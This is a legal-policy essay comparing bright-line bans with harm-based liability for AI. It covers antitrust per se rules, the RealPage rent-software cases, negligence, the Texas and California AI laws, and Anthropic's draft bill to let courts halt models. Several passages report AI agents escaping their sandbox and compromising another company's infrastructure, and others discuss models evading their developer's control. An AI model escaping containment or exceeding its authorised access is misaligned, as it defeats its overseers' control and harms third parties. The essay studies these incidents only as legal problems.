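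The outcome of a per se case can therefore depend on how the court classifies the agreement before applying the ban. *Against The Sliding Scale* argues that the per se "rule" is really a standard for sorting types of agreement. It points out that a merger ends competition between two companies more completely than price fixing does, yet the ban doesn't cover mergers because they may have benefits. The ban is simple to apply once a court has classified an agreement as price fixing, but the classification can take years of argument.

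### Between a ban and a full inquiry

American courts sometimes use a shorter version of the rule of reason called the *quick look*. If an agreement looks plainly harmful, such as a promise between competitors to limit output, the court presumes harm and asks the defendant to justify the agreement, without first requiring the plaintiff to analyse the market. If the defendant offers a plausible benefit, the case usually moves to the full rule of reason. *Moving Beyond Caricature and Characterization* argues that the quick look rests on basic economic reasoning about an agreement's likely effects rather than evidence of its actual effects.

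The choice of test can decide a case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, challenged the California Dental Association's restrictions on advertising by dentists and won in the appeals court under the abbreviated "quick look" test. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the restrictions needed closer examination, since they might protect patients from misleading claims. When the appeals court reviewed the same restrictions again, the FTC lost, partly because it had never measured any rise in prices or fall in output.

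European Union law makes a similar division. Its treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition by "object or effect". The regulator has to prove an effect on the market unless the agreement restricts competition by object, as price fixing between competitors normally does. To decide whether an agreement restricts competition by object, courts examine its terms, aims and economic context. In a 2014 ruling on fees set by a group of French banks, the EU's highest court warned against putting agreements in this category too readily.

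Unlike an American price-fixer, a European company can still try to justify a restriction by object. It must prove that the agreement brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary to achieve them, and that enough competition remains. Price-fixers seldom manage this, but the rule is a useful model for other laws because the regulator doesn't have to prove harm, and an unusual defendant can still try to prove that its conduct is beneficial.

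### What new AI conduct lacks

Supporters of AI bans can cite antitrust law as proof that a legal system can condemn conduct without waiting for harm in each case. But judges had seen a great deal of price fixing before they settled on a ban. The Court rejected its first price-fixing defence in 1897, and *Socony-Vacuum* came 43 years later. The comparison is weaker for AI systems that copy themselves to other computers or do most of the work of designing their successors, because judges have no such experience with them.

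*Maricopa* distinguishes between a new industry and a new practice. If AI companies agreed on what to charge for their models, a court would not need to understand AI to condemn the agreement. A practice that exists only because of AI would have to start under the rule of reason. It might stay there, because the modern test, as Gibson Dunn (2007) reports, reserves per se treatment for restraints that "always or almost always" reduce competition and output. Drink-driving would fail a test that required harm almost every time, and so would an AI practice that only rarely led to disaster.

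Courts have also become reluctant to add new bans. Some makers of brand-name drugs have paid competitors to drop patent challenges and delay selling cheaper versions. In 2013 the Supreme Court put these payments under the rule of reason. *Applying the Rule of Reason in the Post-Actavis World*, by Morgenstern and Pergament, describes the approach as "no quick look, no shortcuts". Carrier and Lemley say courts have not created a new per se category for many decades. If Congress passed a general law against unreasonable AI risks and left judges to develop the bans, the first ban could take a very long time to arrive.

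A legislature does not have to wait for experience with a practice before banning it outright. The need for experience limits judges who are interpreting a vague statute, and *Socony-Vacuum* left any change to the policy on price fixing to Congress. Waiting is also much riskier when the harm would be deaths, which no later ruling can reverse, than when it is overcharging.

This is a good argument that legislatures may, and sometimes should, ban a practice before they have much experience of it, but it does not make them more likely to choose the right practice to ban. *Schwinn* and *Dr. Miles* suggest that a ban imposed before the evidence is available can be a mistake, and such a mistake is harder to detect if the ban applies everywhere. From 1937 to 1975, Congress let individual states permit minimum resale prices. Economists could therefore compare prices in states that did and states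 that did not, and Breyer's dissent in *Leegin* relied on the comparison as evidence that the practice raised prices. A worldwide ban on an AI practice would make such a comparison impossible.

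## Banning competitors' data sharing through pricing software

Even the per se ban on price fixing requires proof that competitors agreed. Landlords who use the same pricing software may never speak to each other. Each signs a separate contract with the software company, sends it confidential records and receives a recommended rent. American courts have spent about four years deciding whether this arrangement breaks antitrust law, and several legislatures have written bans in the meantime.

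### How the software works

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of this software to American apartment buildings. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the federal government's settlement with the company, describes how its main products worked:

1. The software collected confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.
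2. RealPage used the pooled records to train statistical models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, and others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew.
3. The software then applied the models to a particular building, added more of the competitors' data and recommended a rent. The settlement calls this stage *runtime operation*.
4. The landlord accepted or rejected the recommendation, or set the software to accept recommendations automatically.

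The government alleged that some features favoured price increases. For example, the software used competitors' data to calculate a price floor and ceiling for each building. Its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor.

An example with invented numbers shows why shared software might raise rents. Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, and a $50 increase would drive five of them away. The landlord would collect an extra $4,750 from the 95 who stay but lose $7,500 from the five who leave, and so end up $2,750 worse off. Now suppose three of the five would move into empty flats in a competitor's building, also at $1,500. The competitor would gain $4,500, leaving the two landlords together $1,750 better off. A landlord acting alone would leave the rent at $1,500, but software that maximised the landlords' combined profit would raise it, without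 either landlord having to promise the other anything.

Software that pools landlords' information can also change rents when every landlord acts independently, as Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. A landlord with better information about demand will set different prices. This weakens some of the most striking evidence against RealPage. According to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, prosecutors said that one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. That figure alone does not show how much the landlord would have raised rents without the software.

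### The effect on rents

The best available estimate comes from Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They used old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software, and when. They then matched these adoption records to rents and occupancy in the 50 largest American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

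They first compared buildings that used the software with similar nearby buildings that did not. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, the users charged lower rents and filled more of their flats. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Coordination cannot explain the lower rents in the recession, so the software seems to have helped landlords respond to the market. RealPage makes a similar argument in its defence.

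The second comparison was between neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. If the software had only supplied better information, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. But Calder-Wang and Kim caution that higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern.

To separate the two explanations, they built a model of renters' choices in ten cities and tested whether the data fitted better if each landlord maximised its own profit or if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Joint profit fitted better for users of RealPage's software and for users of its main rival's. They found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups, which makes hidden local costs a less likely explanation, since those should have affected both groups. After RealPage bought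 the rival in 2017, the test for the merged company was not statistically significant, perhaps because it had not yet combined the two systems.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month per flat in 2019, and that landlords used the pricing software for about 4.2 million flats. These figures imply a total of about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper puts it at about $1.5 billion. Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the algorithms, so they cannot say how the coordination came about or whether it was illegal.

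The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), and its estimate was much higher. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* gives it as $70 a month per flat, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. The different years may explain part of the gap, but estimates this far apart suggest that the answer depends heavily on the model.

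An article from PYMNTS argues that landlords gain little from coordinating when buildings are nearly full, which is a reason to expect a small effect. In the example above, a competitor with no empty flats could not take in the three departing tenants, so the $50 increase would lose money for the two landlords together as well.

The evidence suggests that shared software probably raises rents somewhat but also has a real benefit. Easterbrook's reasoning about the harm mistakes cause would therefore favour banning the pooling of confidential data rather than pricing software in general.

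### Why older antitrust law struggles

Competitors exchanged prices long before pricing software existed. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. Although they had not agreed to stick to those prices, the Supreme Court found a violation because a few sellers dominated the market and the exchanges tended to stabilise prices.

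Nine years later, in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, the Court considered plasterboard manufacturers who had telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering. It said exchanging prices can sometimes make a market more competitive, so a court has to examine the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. It also held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent. As a result, courts usually judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to prove harm to competition.

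Courts have disagreed about whether the per se ban covers pricing software. In December 2023, the federal judge in Tennessee handling the renters' combined lawsuits against RealPage allowed their main claims to proceed, but under the rule of reason, partly because landlords could reject the software's recommendations and so had not completely handed over their pricing decisions. A year later, in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss similar claims against another software company and held that the per se ban applied. The disagreement resembles the distinction in *Maricopa* between a familiar practice in a new industry and a new practice. The Seattle judge treated the software as a new tool for ordinary price fixing, while the Tennessee judge thought the arrangement differed too much from ordinary price fixing to be condemned automatically.

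*Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025) is the most important appeal so far, but it leaves open whether competitors may share confidential data through a common software supplier. Guests had sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that competing hotels do not restrain trade merely by each buying a licence for the same product. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and they were not arguing that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

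### Four versions of a ban

The table compares four restrictions that avoid some or all of these arguments. San Francisco passed the first such ordinance by an American city in 2024, and others, including Philadelphia and Minneapolis, have followed.

| Measure | What it forbids | Knowledge or intent | What remains lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | Recommending rents from competitors' confidential data; training models on such data if it is less than 12 months old or from an active lease | None | Using public data, a landlord's own data, or older confidential data within set limits |
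| California's AB 325 | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, or while coercing someone to adopt its prices | None stated, but someone must prove an agreement or coercion | Choosing freely to use a shared algorithm, with no agreement between competitors |
| New York's rent law | Setting rents on the recommendations of software that pools data from two or more landlords; helping landlords avoid competing | Knowledge or reckless disregard, for those who help landlords avoid competing | Software that uses only one landlord's data |
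| San Francisco's ordinance | Selling or using software that recommends rents from competitors' non-public data | None | Recommendations based on public data, such as advertised rents |

The RealPage settlement is the most detailed. The Justice Department set the minimum age for records at 12 months because that is the most common lease length, so older records reveal less about current prices. A longer lease might still be running after a year, so the settlement separately excludes active leases. Since only about 7% of leases last longer than 12 months, RealPage may treat any record at least 16 months old as inactive.

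Even with old data, RealPage may not train its existing models to pick up differences between areas smaller than a state, and any new model must be national. It may use actual rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. As an exception, when a landlord lacks two years of records for a building and has no comparable building of its own, RealPage may fill the gap with another landlord's data, but only from a different metropolitan area.

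The settlement also requires any limits on price rises and falls to be symmetrical, and prohibits RealPage from rewarding landlords who accept its recommendations. It lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four, and a monitor checks compliance for at least the first three. If the government accuses RealPage of a breach, it has to show that the breach more likely than not occurred, but it doesn't have to prove that rents rose.

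The settlement's main weakness is that it binds only one company. It also includes no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Settles RealPage Case* (2025). One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (2025) called the settlement "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

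California's law covers every industry, not just housing, but it is the least like a bright-line prohibition. Its first part forbids using a shared algorithm in an agreement that would already violate antitrust law. The part about coercion is newer, and would apply to a software company that punished customers for rejecting its prices. The law's most important change may be that a plaintiff filing a case under California's antitrust act no longer has to allege facts suggesting that the defendants did not act independently.

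New York's law comes closest to banning the software itself, because it applies to pooled data of any type, according to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*. A program that gathers only old or published rents from several landlords could fall within the ban, even though RealPage's settlement and San Francisco's ordinance would allow some such programs. This makes New York's law harder to evade but more overbroad. McQuade (2025) favours reforms that target the critical features of these pricing schemes without burdening the rest. By that measure, San Francisco's focus on non-public data is the better design if landlords cannot coordinate just as well using public data.

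### The free-speech challenge

RealPage sued New York's attorney general on 26 November 2025, before the law took effect. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by restricting lawful advice and analysis. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reports that the company also called the law overbroad and unsupported by evidence.

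On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision that stops landlords from setting rents on the software's recommendations. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that she held the recommendations to be commercial speech even though software generates them. The Constitution protects commercial speech less strongly than political speech, but a law that restricts it must still reasonably fit its purpose. Caproni thought New York's provision would probably fail this test, but called the decision a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

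The ruling is preliminary and covers only part of the law. In October New York asked the court to reverse it (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

If higher courts agree with Caproni, bans of this kind will lose some of their advantage over harm-based standards. New York would still not have to prove that a particular landlord's software raised rents. But it would have to defend the ban as a whole, and that would make the evidence about rents relevant, including the evidence that the software lowered them during a recession. Narrower bans should be easier to defend. RealPage has also challenged a city ordinance in Berkeley, California, on free-speech grounds, so the cities' laws may face the same test.

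The reasoning could apply well beyond housing. The AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* proposes, among other bans, barring companies from using surveillance data to set prices or wages. Devlin expects laws on personalised pricing to be vulnerable if they restrict what software may recommend.

### Lawsuits and statutes compared

| Measure | Started | Outcome by late 2026 |
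|---|---|---|
| Renters' lawsuits | Late 2022 | Court approved settlements in October 2026, after about four years |
| Federal lawsuit | August 2024 | Proposed settlement after 15 months, approved after 21 |
| California's AB 325 | Introduced January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's rent law | Signed October 2025 | In force from 15 December 2025; partly blocked after nine and a half months |

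The table exaggerates how much faster the statutes were, because it starts counting when legislators took up the problem. ProPublica published its investigation in October 2022. RealPage agreed to the federal settlement's restrictions in November 2025 and promised to follow them while the court considered whether to approve the deal. New York's ban took effect three weeks later. Measured from the investigation, the settlement and New York's ban each took a little over three years, and San Francisco acted in about two.

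The litigation is also unfinished. A group of states is still pursuing its own claims and argues that the federal deal does not affect those claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's lawsuit.

Unlike the new statutes, the lawsuits compensated renters for past rents. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the settlements with RealPage and many of the country's largest landlords. Refunds can make a slow ruling less costly to renters, but Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies that renters overpaid more than three times the $360 million in a single year, so most of their loss would never be refunded.

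### Numerical limits on selling personal data

A US Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR Part 202, is an example of a ban on data sharing outside antitrust. It took effect in April 2025 and restricts sales and other transfers of Americans' sensitive data to six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and to companies and people with specified ties to them.

The rule prohibits American companies from selling or licensing such data to these buyers once the amount passes a threshold. The government must show that the seller knew, or reasonably should have known, what it was doing, but does not have to prove that the buyer misused the data or planned to.

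| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Listed personal identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number | 100,000 people |

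The government worries that a hostile state could use the data for espionage or blackmail, or to train AI systems that pick out people worth targeting. The thresholds are lower for data that is more sensitive or harder to change, such as a person's genome, which can't be replaced after a leak the way a phone number can. Certain data about government personnel and sensitive government locations has no minimum, because a single soldier's movements might reveal a secret base.

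The rule still covers data with names removed, since a buyer might be able to identify people by combining datasets. A seller also cannot avoid the limit by splitting one large sale into small ones, because the rule adds up transfers to the same buyer over 12 months. The rule is less strict about contracts with suppliers, employees and investors. A company can give them access to most types of data if it follows set security requirements.

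RealPage's 12-month limit has a factual basis in the length of a typical lease. The data thresholds are rougher, and each is a power of ten. Selling 101 genomes is not noticeably more dangerous than selling 99, so the exact threshold is arbitrary. But a fixed number lets a company find out whether the ban applies by counting its records, without predicting what a foreign government might do with them.

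## Laws that require proof of harm or intent

Negligence law covers AI without a new statute because American courts developed it for accidents in general. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Courts judge the defendant's care only after an accident, so a company releasing an AI model cannot be certain beforehand that it has met the standard, whereas a company selling health records can count them to find out whether the data rule applies.

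### Duty and breach

Anyone whose activity puts other people at risk of physical injury usually owes them reasonable care. Courts are more hesitant to find such a duty when someone else's crime is the immediate cause of the injury, and several of the AI disasters that legislators fear involve a criminal, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help with a virus. A developer could argue that it owes nothing to the victims of a stranger who downloaded its model and removed the safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to write a duty of care for AI companies into federal law. If claimants could sue under it, they would no longer have to establish that a duty exists, but they would still have to prove the other elements of their claim.

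The best-known test of breach comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, ran into a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew had handled the mooring lines badly, but the barge's own attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have called for help in time. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He compared three quantities:

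- *B*, the burden of taking the precaution
- *P*, the probability of an accident without it
- *L*, the loss if the accident happens

Under the *Hand formula*, the defendant is negligent if the burden of taking precautions (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Hand applied it without figures. He noted that the wartime harbour was crowded and that tugs were constantly moving barges about, and concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

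Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose an AI company can spend $5 million on another month of safety testing, which would cut the chance of its model contributing to a $1 billion disaster by 80%. If the chance without the extra testing is 1%, the testing prevents $8 million of expected loss, and skipping it is negligent. If the chance is 0.1%, the testing prevents only $800,000, and the company can skip it without being negligent.

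Barge owners had long experience of barges breaking loose, but nobody has comparable records of disasters involving AI models. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten about the probability, and the verdict would depend on which one the jury believed. This uncertainty does not always help the developer. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, cutting its probability by one in 100,000 is worth $10 million, and the formula would require the testing.

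A developer also cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

### Causation and damage

Suppose company A trains a model and publishes it for anyone to download. Company B adapts it for office work and weakens some of its safeguards. Company C builds an assistant on B's version and connects it to a hospital's booking system. A user tricks the assistant into deleting appointments, and a patient misses urgent treatment.

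The patient has to show that each company's carelessness made a difference. Company A will blame Company B for weakening the safeguards, B will blame Company C for letting the assistant delete records, and C will blame both for supplying a model that a user could trick. The patient could still win, because courts can hold several defendants liable for one injury and divide the damages between them. But the training records, test results and logs belong to the defendants, and rerunning the model may not establish the cause because the same request can produce a different answer.

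Causation is even harder to prove if a criminal could have used another model. If three public models would have given the same help with a cyberattack, each developer can argue that the attack would have happened without its model. Courts have occasionally eased the claimant's burden in related cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a third man in the eye. California's supreme court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. A similar rule could help a claimant who cannot show which model produced the attack code, but it would not defeat the developer's argument that another model would have given the same help.

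Negligence law mainly compensates people for injury and damaged property. Someone who has only lost money, such as a shop that could not take orders while its supplier's computers were down, usually cannot recover it. Negligence law also doesn't cover near misses. If a model escapes its developer's control and engineers shut it down before it does any damage, nobody can sue for negligence, although the escape may be the best available evidence of danger.

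### Unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission can act earlier than a claimant in a negligence suit. The FTC Act allows it to treat a business practice as *unfair* if the practice meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

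The FTC does not have to prove intent. Its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how the test applies to AI. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow innocent customers or accuse them of theft. Most customers did not know about the system, so they could hardly avoid it. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for security in its shops for five years.

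Harm is harder to prove when it is only likely. LabMD, a medical testing company, let a file with details of about 9,300 patients leak onto a file-sharing network. The FTC brought a case in 2013, but its own administrative judge dismissed it in 2015 because there was no evidence that anyone had misused the data and the judge thought future harm was possible rather than likely. The commissioners overruled the judge. In 2018, four years after LabMD went out of business, a federal appeals court threw out the commissioners' order because it required the company to make its security reasonable without specifying how.

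The word "consumers" also limits the test. The test suits a chatbot that deceives its customers better than a model that helps someone attack a city, because most victims of the attack would never have dealt with the developer.

### Intent and the Texas law

Texas's AI law, HB 149, has been in force since January 2026. Besides the discrimination clause, it forbids building or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence against others or crime. It also forbids building one with the *sole* intent of violating people's constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material.

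A defendant can easily rebut a claim of "sole" intent, because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and a prosecutor could rarely show that its developer had only a forbidden one in mind. The discrimination clause does not require sole intent, but under it a discriminatory result alone does not prove that the developer meant to discriminate. A prosecutor would need other evidence of intent, such as emails, marketing plans or the instructions that engineers gave the model.

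Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The office may demand a description of the system's purpose, training data and known limitations, but it must give the company 60 days to correct the problem before suing. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot correct. A company has a defence if somebody else used its system in a forbidden way, or if it discovered the violation through its own testing. The second defence is sensible because it removes one reason a company might have for not testing.

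HB 149 restricts few honest projects, but it also misses most of the harm. If a companion chatbot urges a lonely teenager towards suicide, and its developer only wanted people to keep chatting, the developer has probably not broken the clause on suicide, which requires intent. A negligence claim would at least let the family argue that the developer should have foreseen the danger.

### When nobody intended what the model did

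Some AI systems have already done things that would be crimes if a person had done them on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) lists this incident among several containment failures that developers and a British government institute disclosed that summer. The main US federal hacking statute applies to a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation, and such a person is hard to identify in this case.

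When an employee commits a crime at work for the company's benefit, courts normally attribute the employee's intent to the company. American law doesn't regard a computer program as an employee or a legal agent, so a court cannot simply attribute an AI model's "intent" to its developer. The court could consider the intent of the person who instructed the model, but someone who tells a model to solve a test problem has not told it to break into another company.

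Legislators could instead require only proof of recklessness. A company that had seen its agents escape in earlier tests and then ran them again with the same weak barriers might be reckless, even if it hoped they would not escape again. The first escape would still be hard to punish.

Under California's SB 53, the incidents that count as catastrophic include unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Nobody has to identify a guilty person, but murder and theft depend on intent, so a court may have to decide what a human doing the same thing would have been thinking.

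### Catastrophic risk as a legal test

SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three types: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. This definition avoids some of the problems of negligence because it requires only a risk of harm, and "materially contribute" allows several companies to share responsibility for the same danger. But the single-incident requirement excludes a model that helps with a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each.

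In California, the definition mostly determines what large developers must publish about how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can fine them if they don't follow their own plans, but the definition does not give any official the power to stop a model.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed that a government agency should have that power. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports or completed an independent evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. All but the last of these grounds resemble bright-line prohibitions, because the agency would not need to prove any danger. To guard against abuse, the framework suggested barring the agency from acting on its own assessment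 of risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter in an essay accompanying the framework. He wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October asked much more of the government.

| | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
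|---|---|---|---|
| Required risk | Foreseeable and material | Significant, after counting safeguards | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | In line with California's | The same figures |
| Main consequence | The developer must publish its safety plans and report incidents | Fines, a ban on new releases or limits on existing models | A court order blocking the model |
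| Could missing reports alone stop a release? | No | Yes | No |

### How the draft would block a model

Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, dates the draft's last edits to 29 September and gives the length of a blocking order as 45 days. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. An independent evaluator, which the developer may pay, finds an imminent risk and reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
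2. Commerce petitions a federal court. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, identifies it as the district court in Washington, D.C.
3. Commerce proves that the risk is foreseeable, imminent and large enough, and that it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.
4. Commerce also has to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).
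5. The court reaches its own view on every question, without deferring to Commerce or to the evaluator.
6. Before it issues an order, the court considers the harm that the order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The draft also bars every other federal agency and official from suspending a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). According to Hashim, state legislatures and courts could not suspend one because of catastrophic risk either.

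Commerce has to satisfy all of these requirements, however reasonable each may look on its own. Suppose it has an 80% chance of persuading the judge on each of five points: imminence, scale, source, lack of alternatives and the balance of harms. If the five points were independent, its chance of winning would be about 33%. The real chance would be higher, because a judge who accepts that an attack is imminent will probably accept other parts of the case too, but it would still be well below 80%.

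陈 observes that no AI incident disclosed so far would have met the threshold. The threshold could still be right, because a power meant for catastrophes should go unused in years without one. But Commerce and the court would have no precedent to follow when they first needed the power.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the test an "absurdly high bar" and argued that the bill would leave people less safe than no bill at all. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the court must consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the omission is less damaging because Commerce would already have proved an imminent catastrophe before the court reached that question. Calvin's more serious objection is that, because the bill would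 displace other powers to stop a model, it would probably make a dangerous one harder to block than under existing law.

Hashim also criticises the evaluators, who could certify themselves. He quotes LawAI's Charlie Bullock, who expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This weakens the whole procedure, because an evaluator's report is likely to be Commerce's main source of evidence. Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on company security and some provisions for automated AI research.

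Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X. He said that the risk thresholds came directly from California law and that it might be time to reconsider the figures. He also said that the bill would not excuse companies from liability and that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", and he promised to revise the wording on state laws.

Cimino is right about where the figures came from, but California uses them to decide what developers must disclose. A high threshold does little damage there, because at worst a developer leaves a smaller danger out of its report. Under the draft, the same figures determine whether a court can stop the model.

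Cimino also compared the procedure with how American law handles urgent dangers at work. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that workplace accidents are ordinary risks, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He added that the workplace law is quicker than the procedure, because a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been told. Such an order lasts at most five days. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

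The workplace statute differs from the draft in two other ways. The prospect of a single death is enough for a court to act. The statute also defines a danger as imminent if it could kill someone before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it, so a court may step in earlier when that process is slower. A similar definition would fix much of what is wrong with Anthropic's draft while still requiring proof.

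Anthropic has since moved some way from the draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves, which is closer to a limit on conduct than to a harm test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said in December that he had not read the draft and that his staff had gone beyond what he intended. He also said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

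### The case for requiring proof

Requiring proof of harm protects useful work, because most of what a powerful model does is harmless. A model that can find flaws in software, for example, helps the people who repair them as well as attackers. A harm test lets a developer sell such a model and holds the developer responsible if something goes wrong. Anthropic relied on this argument in 2024 when it objected to pre-harm enforcement in California. In a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company described the catastrophes as still hypothetical and asked the state to hold companies responsible for actual ones instead. The argument is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real companies, and it never dealt well with disasters too large for any company to pay for.

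Harm tests also restrain officials. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) persuaded a judge to issue an emergency order against the cryptocurrency business DEBT Box without first hearing from the defendants. Within days the company's token had lost more than 56% of its price, or over $340 million in market value, according to Ballard Spahr's *Overreach and Misrepresentation* (2024). Months later, after the defendants had a chance to respond, the judge cancelled the order for lack of evidence of imminent harm and expressed concern that the SEC had misled the court. The law had required that evidence from the start, but the requirement protected the defendants only once they could challenge the SEC's claims. This suggests that a quick hearing after an emergency order matters more than a heavy burden of proof before it.

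Anthropic has particular reason to distrust officials. In 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on the military use of its models. A federal court in California ruled against the government, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from the executive branch. That motive may explain why the draft places a heavy burden on Commerce, but it doesn't show that the concern is mistaken, since an official with the power to halt any model on suspicion could also use the threat of a halt to pressure a company.

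The third advantage is that harm tests can apply to conduct that no legislator imagined. Hand's formula works as well for AI agents as for barges, whereas a ban on six listed capabilities does not cover a seventh. The draft loses much of this advantage because it covers only three sources of danger. A catastrophe from any other source would fall outside it, however strong the proof.

### What an official must gather before acting

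The table sets out what Commerce would probably need under the draft.

| What Commerce must prove | Likely evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | Test results, including tests with the safeguards off | The developer and its evaluator |
| The danger comes from one of the three sources | A credible account of how the disaster would happen | Weapons and security experts |
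| The harm would be large enough | A forecast of deaths or losses from one incident | Nobody; experts would have to estimate it |
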